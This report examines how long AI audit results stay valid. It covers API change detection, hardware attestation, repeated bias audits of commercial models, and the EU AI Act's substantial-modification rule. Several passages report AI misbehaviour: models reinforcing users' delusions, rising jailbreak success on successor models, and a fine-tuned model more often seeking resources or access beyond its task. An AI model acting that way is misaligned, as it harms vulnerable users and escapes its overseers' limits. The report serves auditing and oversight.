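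Over more than four months of monitoring, 189 endpoints showed 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had 2.2 per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public. Most of these findings could not be checked against an independent record. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details when asked, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method also works only where the API returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints did.

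A newer method needs only the text a model returns. At temperature zero, a setting that makes a model pick its top-scoring token, some prompts leave two tokens tied for the top score, so identical requests sometimes return one and sometimes the other. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and then only one token appears. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, checked up to five such prompts three times each.

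One prompt would not be enough, because an unchanged model choosing between two equally likely tokens returns the same one three times running in a quarter of checks (2 × ½ × ½ × ½). The chance that all five prompts do so is about 1 in 1,000. Hourly monitoring would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Over 23 days of daily checks, 8 of 53 endpoints showed lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The search for tied prompts succeeded on 78 per cent of the endpoints tried, and the method fails where the provider hides the start of the model's reasoning.

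### What fingerprints miss

A dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the real model. It could also substitute a cheaper model for a fraction of requests, which, as *API-TAIL* (2026) points out, cannot be detected from any single response. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several tests against such tactics. Classifiers trained to identify models by their style did no better than chance at telling compressed models from the originals. Asking a model its name revealed at most its family, and a single instruction could make a Gemma or Mistral model answer that it was Llama. Gao and colleagues' comparison test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time.

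Tests of which model is in use can also wrongly accuse honest providers. *CertClaim* (2026) criticises tests that compare a service with one reference configuration, because an honest change in deployment looks like a different model. *AgentProv* (2026) found that a provider's standing instructions could cause this error in tests that examine a model's text. It compares the model's choices of tools instead, and detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models it evaluated. *CertClaim* objects that new instructions may change those choices too.

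This weakness matters less for the hiring tool, because a change in instructions could alter applicants' scores just as new weights could. The auditor mainly needs to know that something changed, and can look for the cause afterwards. But a very sensitive test will also detect changes that have no effect on fairness, so a detected change should lead to an investigation rather than an automatic fail.

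A monitor that detects no change doesn't prove that nothing changed. A stricter drugs filter could block an addiction nurse's CV without changing the answer to "x". *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, warns that passing a statistical test does not certify that a service is faithful, since the test covers only the samples evaluated.

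These tests are most useful as an inexpensive way to flag possible changes between audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions fail. It also recommends automated monitoring of API behaviour to detect when that happens.

### Attestation by secure hardware

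Secure hardware could let customers rely partly on evidence from a chip instead of the provider's word. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the software loaded there and signs the hash with a key built into the hardware. A customer can check the signature and compare the hash with the expected one.

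Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that extends this to the whole chain:

1. The provider can first compress the model inside the protected area, which signs a statement linking the original to the compressed copy.
2. The provider and the auditor load the encrypted model and tests, so neither sees the other's material. The protected area runs the tests and publishes a signed statement that links the model's hash, the tests and the result.
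3. When a customer sends a request, the protected area checks that the model's hash matches the audited one. It returns the answer with a signed statement linking the model, the audit result, the request and the answer.

If the AI developer had used this system, the software company would have detected the replacement in May on the first request. It would also detect rerouting, because an answer from an unprotected server would lack a valid statement. Whether the system covers the other components depends on its design. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes a design that also attests to the standing instructions. But the software company's own instructions and skills database are outside the developer's protected hardware, so the employer would need separate evidence about them.

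A signed test result also doesn't show that the tests were good. Imamura points out that a developer could run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones, and recommends that anyone relying on a result specify in advance which audits they require.

Attackers can compromise the hardware itself. Imamura cites an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers extracted signing keys with equipment costing under $1,000. An attacker with such a key can forge statements. Because the attack requires physical access to the machine, Imamura recommends that a neutral third party host the auditing hardware.

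The prototype was expensive to run. With a compressed copy of a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected area and $2.61 on comparable ordinary processors. The protected version cost about 48 times as much as running the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), which cost $0.12, but most of that gap comes from the lack of a GPU rather than from the protection. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with GPUs that support protected computing, but they did not test this. Signing every answer would add to the cost. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* reduces this added cost by combining the hashes of many outputs into one, which the hardware signs once.

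Researchers disagree about whether this technique is ready for large models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) considers it impractical to run them entirely inside protected hardware, because memory is limited and performance is slower. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates the technique as two to three years from deployment and attributes the delay to product decisions rather than missing technology. Google, Amazon and Nvidia already sell or document suitable components, but none of the four vendors Ansari examined (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) offers attested answers through its model API. Ansari relied on vendor documents and published research, not a trial with a very large model, so the objection about memory and speed still stands for the largest models.

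Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust a chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats and hidden instructions, then proves that an answer is consistent with them without revealing any of them. Song's system checks a random sample of the computation, and a customer can verify a proof in about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Producing a proof took 450 seconds on a GPU for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Stricter settings require more computation, and separate filters need their own commitments.

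The software company cannot yet buy a model from those four vendors that comes with either kind of proof. It could instead run an openly released model on rented protected hardware and have the auditor test that exact copy. It would then control its own updates, but would have to find and install any fixes itself.

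## How long an audit result stays true

With a reliable version record, the employer could identify which model the auditor tested in March, but not how long the findings will still describe the scores that applicants receive. Under New York's law, a bias audit is valid for a year, which makes sense only if the tool behaves much the same throughout that year. Facchini (2026) tested this assumption in *Auditing a Moving Target* by repeating one audit of commercial models over 13 months.

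### An audit repeated over 13 months

Each model played a venture capitalist. It read a short pitch for a start-up, decided whether to invest and, if so, named an amount in euros. Within each comparison, only the founder's name, the matching pronouns and the university changed. The 36 names signalled the founder's gender and one of six origins. Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua were the elite universities, and Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology were their less prestigious counterparts in the same countries. The 36 names and six universities made 216 founders. Each model judged every founder 25 times, so one run produced 5,400 answers.

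Facchini ran the audit on 14 September 2025, 14 September 2026 and five weeks later, in October 2026. The three rounds took 248,400 calls to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic. The first two rounds used a pitch for an AI language-learning tool, and the last added five other businesses, including bookkeeping software and a physiotherapy app.

The main result is the elite premium, the extra money a model gives to founders from elite universities. Education is not a protected characteristic, and an investor might have economic reasons to prefer a Harvard graduate, so the audit shows how long a measured disparity lasts but not whether it is unfair.

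Facchini reports the premium as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the individual amounts vary. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave elite founders 16,950 euros more on average, and its amounts had a standard deviation of about 36,000 euros, so d was 16,950 / 36,000 = 0.47. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

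### The same snapshot a year later

Only one of the four models in the first round, GPT-4.1, was still available under the same snapshot name a year later. The two rounds used identical prompts, so wording cannot explain any difference in the answers. The table shows the nine effects the audit measured. Positive numbers mean more money than the comparison group received.

| Effect on the amount (Cohen's d) | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
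|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| University in China, compared with the US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in the UK, compared with the US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

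A joint test of all nine effects found that the pattern had changed between the two Septembers (p = 0.005, so chance alone would produce differences this large about once in 200 times). It was harder to tell which effects had changed, because testing nine independent effects at the usual 5 per cent level carries a 37 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Facchini therefore applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests.

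The outcome then depended on what counted as a separate observation. When every answer counted separately, four changes passed: the smaller elite premium, the disappearance of the French premium, and the two smaller university penalties. The stricter analysis grouped the answers by founder name, because an auditor wants to know whether a result would hold for names outside the test. No single effect passed that analysis.

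The elite premium may still have changed. With 36 names, the stricter analysis could reliably detect only a change of about 0.18 or more, nearly twice the change Facchini observed. A separate test ruled out a change of 0.20 or more in five of the nine effects, including the elite premium. So the September 2025 audit was still right that GPT-4.1 favoured elite founders, and the premium had probably not halved, but the audit's figure for its exact size was no longer reliable.

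The October repeat shows how much the same model varies over a short period. GPT-4.1's elite premium moved by only 0.01 in five weeks, a tenth of its change over the year. But for female founders and for Latinx and Kurdish names, the change over the year was less than twice the five-week change, so it could be ordinary variation.

Other models were much less steady. Over the same five weeks, the premium for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a change that passed even the stricter analysis. The premium for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but this change did not pass. It had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. With only one repeat per model, Facchini could not separate a provider's update from normal fluctuation. An auditor of the hiring tool could avoid this problem by running the March test several times, on different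 days, before signing the report.

### What the replacement models did

The other three models from the first round were no longer available by the same route. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from its standard service. Facchini instead tested the successors their providers offered, and also compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

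The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs of the language-learning pitch, across five providers and all three dates. Its size and form varied, and the two ways of measuring it often gave conflicting results.

| Original and successor | Cohen's d | Average gap in euros |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 to 0.34 | 12,966 to 24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.42 to 0.41 | 32,141 to 21,051 |
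| DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V4 | 0.24 to 0.77 | 31,421 to 75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 and Mistral Large 2512 | 0.23 to 0.51 | 24,084 to 19,691 |

Mistral's Cohen's d more than doubled from the older model to the newer one, even though the gap in euros shrank. Cohen's d rose because the standard deviation of the model's amounts fell from 106,000 euros to 39,000. The new model could therefore fail an audit that sets a limit on Cohen's d but pass one that sets a limit in euros.

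The change at DeepSeek matters more to anyone writing audit criteria, because the bias shifted from the amount invested to the decision to invest. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, among those it funded, gave them 30,435 euros more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only 9,403 euros more. An audit of funded founders alone would have found that the gap had fallen by two-thirds, although the average gap across all founders had more than doubled. The hiring tool could change in the same way, with the average scores of shortlisted men and women converging while fewer women reach the shortlist.

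In all four pairs, the nine effects taken together differed between the original and the successor. Only the two OpenAI models were tested on the same day, and their difference in the elite premium was not significant after correction. The models in the other three pairs were tested a year apart, so their differences could reflect the new model, the elapsed time, or both. Only DeepSeek's change in the elite premium passed the strictest correction across all four pairs.

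### How much notice providers give

Facchini also examined 43 passages from the public documentation, policies and contract terms of the five providers and Together AI, as they stood in late October 2026.

| Company | Stated minimum notice for generally available models | What happened to the audited model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months' notice for GPT-4.1, which shuts down on 14 January 2027 |
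| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months' notice for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 stays until at least 1 September 2027 |
| Google | None | About 3.5 months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date on record for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice stated in their own policies. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model or a fixed notice period before changes, and the providers can edit the documentation that sets these periods. One person coded the passages with help from a language model. Large customers may also have negotiated better terms privately.

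An employer needs to know a model's total lifetime as well as its notice period. GPT-4.1 will have lasted 21 months from its release, Mistral Large 2411 lasted about 18 and Gemini 2.0 Flash almost 16, but DeepSeek-V3.1 left Together AI's standard service less than nine months after its release. An employer who adopts a new snapshot and has it audited immediately could therefore often keep using it for a year after the audit, but probably not if the audit takes place halfway through the snapshot's life.

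Even a snapshot that stays available can change its behavior over time. OpenAI warns in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the same model's output. Anthropic promises that its snapshots will stay the same, but the promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. In July 2026, Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. Google has gone further by sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to a new model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, since 8 October 2026. It announced this in its changelog, which an auditor who looks only at the model's answers would not see.

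### The theory of evidence anchoring

Facchini explains these results with a theory called evidence anchoring. A whole class of models can share a bias, for example because they all learned from texts in which investors rewarded elite degrees, but an audit provides evidence about only one model on one date. If an outside company controls that model, the evidence can go out of date while the bias persists, and neither the customer nor the regulator can tell from the audit report when that happens. In the hiring case, the employer is accountable for the tool's decisions, but the AI developer decides when the model changes.

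Under the theory, evidence can expire in two ways. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but serves it differently, for example behind a new filter. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model.

One proposed remedy is for auditors to test a provider's successive models as a class. Another is for providers to give customers more control through stable snapshots, advance notice of changes and a version record with every response. An organisation that runs an open model on its own servers already has this control, so under the theory an ordinary audit should be enough, but Facchini tested only models that a provider controls.

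By the paper's own criteria, the theory would be wrong about language models if the bias vanished in the successors, if the successors showed the same effects as the originals, or if providers had to announce changes in advance. None of these happened, but the test favored the theory in several ways. Facchini developed the theory after collecting the data from both Septembers. The elite premium was a suitable test case partly because it was present in all the models, so its persistence is weak evidence of how often other biases persist. The theory also predicted that the measured effects would change, but not in which direction.

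The clearest advance prediction was for the October round, in which Facchini expected a positive premium for every model and pitch. The data supported this in 33 of 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The evidence for drift within a single snapshot is weaker because it comes from one model, GPT-4.1, with incomplete records. In 2025 the audit software did not save the identifier of the model that answered. Billing records roughly confirm that the three other models were used, but none survive for GPT-4.1, so the only evidence of which model was requested is the code that made the calls. Even with complete records, the answers alone could not show whether OpenAI had changed a setting or replaced the weights.

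### Do other biases persist from one model to the next?

Some studies support the idea that a whole class of models can share a bias. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared the fictional workers that models from different providers invented for 41 occupations, and found similar patterns of race and gender, although Google's Gemini had partly moved away from the pattern for race. Shared training data would explain the similarity.

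Other biases have shrunk or changed direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), the most relevant study for the hiring tool, audited 14 models that screened CVs. OpenAI's models favoured White applicants over Black applicants by 2.12 percentage points in 2023, favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no measurable gap in 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gap. An employer still relying on the 2023 result in 2024 would have been watching for discrimination against the wrong group.

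A bias that fades can also return. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) followed five generations of OpenAI models and found that bias in the characters the models invented often rebounded in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Bias can also disappear from one task but remain in others. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no measurable disparity in the open models it tested, although earlier research had found gaps in older models. The same model families still show name-based bias in other tasks. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) found that the size of the bias varied widely even among recent models, based on tests of ten models from nine companies.

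These results are a problem for the theory of evidence anchoring. Its defenders could say that a bias that fades in the next model never belonged to the class. But then auditors could only find out which biases belong to the class by testing later models, which a class audit was supposed to make unnecessary.

A class audit would still be useful as a warning. After 16 positive results, an investor should expect the next model to favour elite founders too. But where the criterion is a number, such as the hiring tool's minimum impact ratio of 0.8, a class audit cannot replace a test of the new model, because the size of the premium varied about fivefold across the 16 runs.

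### Repeated tests of accuracy and safety

Well before these bias audits, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. The June version of GPT-4 had stopped working through the problem step by step and called almost every number composite. Half the numbers in the test were prime, so answering this way was enough to score about 50 per cent.

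The result also depended on the scoring method. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks, they found that the share of correct programs had risen from 52 per cent in the earlier version to 70 per cent in June. The same update would have been a serious failure for a company that fed the code straight into other software, but an improvement for a programmer who copied it by hand.

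The two models' safety changed in opposite directions between March and June. GPT-4 directly answered 21 per cent of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2 to 8 per cent. When Chen and colleagues added a well-known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, GPT-4 answered 78 per cent in March and 31 per cent in June.

They also checked how often the same version gave different answers when run twice, which later studies often omitted. Between March and June, GPT-3.5 changed 27 per cent of its answers to an opinion survey. Running the same version twice changed only 2.8 per cent of answers for March and 7.0 per cent for June, so most of the difference came from the update. On a medical exam, GPT-4's score fell by only about four points, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed. Similarly, the hiring tool's average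 score could stay almost the same while many applicants moved onto or off the shortlist.

More recent tests have also found large changes. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how OpenAI's models respond to a simulated user who shows signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. They compared their October 2025 results with those of an earlier project that had used the same 14 opening messages in August. In August, the model offered under the alias "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, about ten times as often as helpful behaviour. In October, helpful behaviour was more common by a similar margin. The results for the older ChatGPT-4o were roughly the same in both months.

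A new model can be less safe than the one it replaces. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to four models and later to their successors. The share of attacks that produced a harmful answer rose from 19 to 27 per cent between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and from 9 to 19 per cent between Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5. It fell from 62 to 55 per cent for Mistral's Pixtral and from 39 to 34 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen. The ranking of the four families did not change, with Claude the safest and Pixtral the least safe. The paper gives conflicting figures for the first round, but those quoted here match the changes it reports. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security in AI-written code, cites a similar finding by Liu and colleagues that updates to GPT, Llama and Qwen did not consistently make them harder to attack.

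### Findings of stability

Other repeated tests found little change. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on a personality questionnaire stayed stable for about four months and across two versions. Facchini cites Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2025), who found that an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 gave largely the same responses to tests of 18 biases in managers' decisions. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) found that GPT-4.1's average performance on a data-analysis task was fairly steady over five days.

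*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) reports the most detailed stability test, which sent the same physics problem to one GPT-4o snapshot ten times every three hours for almost three months, from August to October 2025. The 6,930 answers showed no long-term rise or fall in performance, but scores followed daily and weekly rhythms. These rhythms accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in the average scores and moved them by up to 14 per cent of the scale. Providers might be saving computing power at busy times, but the study did not test this explanation. Because of these rhythms, an auditor who ran every test on one afternoon could record an unusually good or bad result even if nothing had changed permanently.

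*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used the same GPT-4o snapshot to evaluate AI agents that adapt to feedback. A measure of how strongly its evaluations influenced the agents averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026, but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper attributes the change to a silent update, after checks showed that the procedure and the snapshot name were the same. An undetected fault in the test software could also produce an exact zero every time, so the result is weaker evidence of an update than the size of the change suggests.

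An audit that finds a model stable may also apply only to the settings the auditor tested. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. The test measured how often the model turned down chances to gain more resources or access than its task required. When the model reasoned before answering, the rate was only 1.2 percentage points lower than for the comparison version, a difference within the noise. Without reasoning, it was 30.4 points lower. A company that turns off reasoning to save money could therefore expose a change that a repeat audit with reasoning on had missed.

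## When the law treats an updated system as a new one

Because updates can greatly change an AI system's behaviour, regulators need a rule for which changes invalidate an earlier assessment. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" legally becomes a new system and needs a new conformity assessment, even if it keeps its name, customers and most of its code.

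### Three questions about a change

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification, and Article 43(4) requires the new assessment. Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, explains the purpose of the rule. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendments left the definition alone. A provider can apply it by asking three questions in order:

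1. Did the intended purpose change? If so, the system needs a new assessment.
2. If not, did the provider plan the change and document it at the first assessment? If so, the old assessment still stands.
3. If not, does the change affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems? If so, the system needs a new assessment.

The intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use, and an auditor can find it in the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales materials. The software company could therefore change the hiring tool's purpose without changing its code, for example by advertising it as a way to choose which staff to make redundant.

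Strictly, the words "not foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23) also apply to changes of purpose. But a provider that planned for a second purpose would have had to assess the system for that purpose at the start, so asking about purpose first should give the same answer.

The third question is the hardest because the Act's wording is inconsistent. Under Article 3(23), compliance must actually be "affected", while under Recital 128 it is enough that a change "may affect" it. For a new model that nobody has tested, the recital already points to a new assessment, but the article does not. Recitals guide how courts interpret the Act but are not binding on their own.

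It is also unclear whether an improvement counts as a substantial modification. An update that raises the women's impact ratio from 0.875 to 0.95 affects how well the tool meets the requirements on bias. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, compares the Act's definition with the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules. Under the Blue Guide, a modified product counts as new only if the change creates a different hazard or raises the level of risk, so the fairer hiring tool would not need a new assessment. The Blue Guide also limits the cost of a new assessment by not requiring the provider to repeat tests on anything the change did not affect.

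### Three updates of one hiring tool

Schnurr tests the rule on a hiring tool much like the one in this example. The table applies the three questions to two of Schnurr's cases and one planned update.

| Update | New purpose? | Planned and documented? | Affects compliance? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employer uses the tool to choose staff for promotion | Yes | No | Does not matter | New assessment |
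| The software company refreshes the skills database every quarter, within limits it set and tested | No | Yes | Does not matter | Old assessment stands |
| The AI developer replaces the model in May | No | No | Depends on test results | New assessment if it does |

In the promotion case, the employer feeds the tool performance reviews and attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification. Under Article 25, the employer then becomes the provider of the modified tool, with all of a provider's duties, and the software company must give it information and technical access. But the Act does not appear to require the employer to tell the software company about the change, so the company may keep monitoring a tool that its customer now uses for something else.

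For the database refresh, the company described the procedure at the first assessment and set a limit, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for every group defined by sex and age. A refresh that meets the limit needs no new assessment. If a refresh lowers the ratio for older women to 0.64, it is outside the plan, and the company has to ask the third question.

The software company did nothing to cause the May replacement, but Article 3(23) covers any change to the system and does not mention who makes it. If the company reruns its tests and the women's ratio has fallen from 0.875 to 0.70, compliance has clearly suffered and the tool needs a new assessment. A fall to 0.86 is much harder to judge, because the Act gives no minimum figure for the effect on compliance.

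The company could try to avoid the problem by writing in its first assessment that it may move to later versions of the model. Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment, since a broader one covers more later changes. However, merely mentioning new versions would be weak protection, because Recital 128 exempts changes that the provider has both determined in advance and assessed, and nobody can assess a model that does not exist yet. The company could instead commit to a test that every new version must pass before it scores any applicant. This works only if the company calls a fixed snapshot, because an alias can switch to a new version before the company has tested it.

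Schnurr does not settle how the law treats other common changes. An employer might extend the tool from entry-level shop jobs to all its vacancies, or lower the shortlisting cut-off in a settings menu that the software company provides. Both changes can affect who gets rejected without any new code or data. It is also unclear whether the software company is doing research or already putting a modified system into use when it sends a tenth of applicants to a new version to see how it performs. The Act's research exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, for which Article 60 has separate rules on testing plans, registration and consent.

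The Commission's notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned guidelines on substantial modification, but these had not been published when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. Schnurr recommends lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, like those that already exist for medical software, and wants the rule to exclude routine updates. Software companies would benefit from that recommendation, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series in which the paper appeared. But Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one.

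### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 of the Act sets different assessment routes for different systems. The Act does not require an outside examiner for most stand-alone high-risk systems. National authorities designate these examiners, which the Act calls notified bodies.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them; otherwise a notified body |
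| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice | The provider |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery | Whoever the law on that product names, which may be a notified body or, under some laws, a maker that applies harmonised standards |

The hiring tool is in the employment group, so the software company assesses it without an outside assessor, before the first sale and again after a substantial modification. The AI Act therefore does not require the independent audit done in March, though New York's law or a cautious customer might.

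The assessment route also determines who decides whether a change is substantial. If a notified body has certified a biometric system under the Annex VII procedure, the provider must tell it about planned changes that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The notified body then decides whether those changes need a new assessment. The software company decides this for its own tool, and an authority can disagree later only if it learns of the change. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) warns that competing firms may exploit vague rules to avoid the cost of a new assessment.

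Even a notified body's certificate can outlast the model in the system it covers. Certificates can last up to four years for stand-alone systems and up to five for AI in regulated products. If models last about as long as GPT-4.1's 21 months, a provider could have to replace the model twice during a four-year certificate. The notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if it finds the system no longer complies.

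The Commission can extend third-party assessment to employment and the other self-assessed areas without a new law. Under Article 43(6), it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Until the Commission extends it, the Act relies on third parties mainly for biometrics and for products that already needed third-party assessment. Even for those products, the July amendments clarified that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use an outside body, according to the Official Journal of the European Union.

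The amendments expanded the role of the Commission's AI Office, which now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If the AI developer sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise that tool, while the software company answers to a national authority. Neither company would need an outside assessment before selling its tool.

### Monitoring duties and the new dates

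The software company decides whether a change is substantial, and what it knows about the change comes largely from its own monitoring. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data, including data from deployers, for as long as people use the system, and to evaluate whether the system still complies. For the hiring tool, that would mean obtaining shortlists from employers and recalculating the impact ratio.

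Monitoring also covers failures that involve no modification. Suppose applicants learn which phrases score well and the women's ratio falls to 0.75. The tool has not changed, so Article 3(23) doesn't apply and the company doesn't need a new assessment, but it still has to notice the problem and correct it. A correction that was not part of the original plan may itself be a substantial modification.

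Providers do not yet know what regulators will expect of a monitoring plan. The original Act called for a binding template by February 2026. The amended Article 72 instead calls for guidance that includes a template, which the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt, three months before the duties begin for hiring tools.

That start date, 2 December 2027, applies to all stand-alone high-risk systems and replaces 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products. Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments are more cosmetic than real and have only bought the EU time. That criticism is fair for the rule on updates, since the delay settled none of the questions about what counts as a substantial change.

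The rule on updates also decides whether these requirements apply to some older systems. Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 177 equates a significant change with a substantial modification. A hiring tool on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years if its provider never substantially modified it. This gives the provider a strong reason to describe every update as minor.

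### Ferrario's theory of when a system stays the same

Calling an updated system "new" is a judgement about identity. Philosophers have long asked whether a ship is the same ship after its owner replaces every plank. Ferrario argues that the AI Act contains an implicit answer for AI systems, based on what a system is for and whether it still works properly.

Ferrario adapts a theory of artefacts by the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas, who define a made object by its function and the social setting in which people design and use it. For AI, Ferrario describes that setting with a trustworthiness profile, which lists the requirements a system must meet in its context and how to measure each one. The trustworthiness level summarises how well the system meets them at a given time. A system remains the same between two dates if its function, profile and level are the same on both.

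Each part of this theory has a counterpart in the Act. The intended purpose corresponds to the function, and the requirements that the provider documents at the conformity assessment correspond to the profile. Monitoring after release tracks the level. A substantial modification legally ends the old system. On this view, the model's weights do not matter in themselves. The software company could replace all of them and still have the same hiring tool, but selling it for promotion decisions would create a new tool even if the weights stayed the same.

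Ferrario illustrates the theory with an AI system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease among older patients, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. Its accuracy stays stable. The provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment. Under Ferrario's theory, the clinicians are right unless the provider had planned the changes, because the new constraints and explanations altered the system's profile.

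This is a helpful account of why accuracy alone cannot settle the matter. It is less successful at saying how much change is too much. The Act sets no formula for an overall level of trustworthiness, and Ferrario proposes that providers supply one. Ferrario and Hatherley write it as

T(t) = L(m(t)),

where m(t) is the list of measurements at time t, and L sorts each possible list into one of a few levels. In their simplest example, accuracy is the only measurement and the boundaries are 0.68 and 0.9. A fall from 0.95 to 0.91 leaves the system at the top level, while a fall from 0.91 to 0.89 moves it down and should prompt a review.

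They prefer steps to a smooth scale so that small fluctuations do not keep triggering alerts. But a system whose accuracy wavers between 0.899 and 0.901 would trigger alerts under their method too. A more serious objection is that the method combines several requirements in one level. Ferrario would tolerate a temporary decline in one requirement if the others stay high. For the hiring tool, that could mean accepting a fall in fairness because cybersecurity is excellent, which discrimination law does not allow. A separate minimum for each requirement would avoid this, but Ferrario rejects judging the requirements one by one because small deviations would cause too many alerts.

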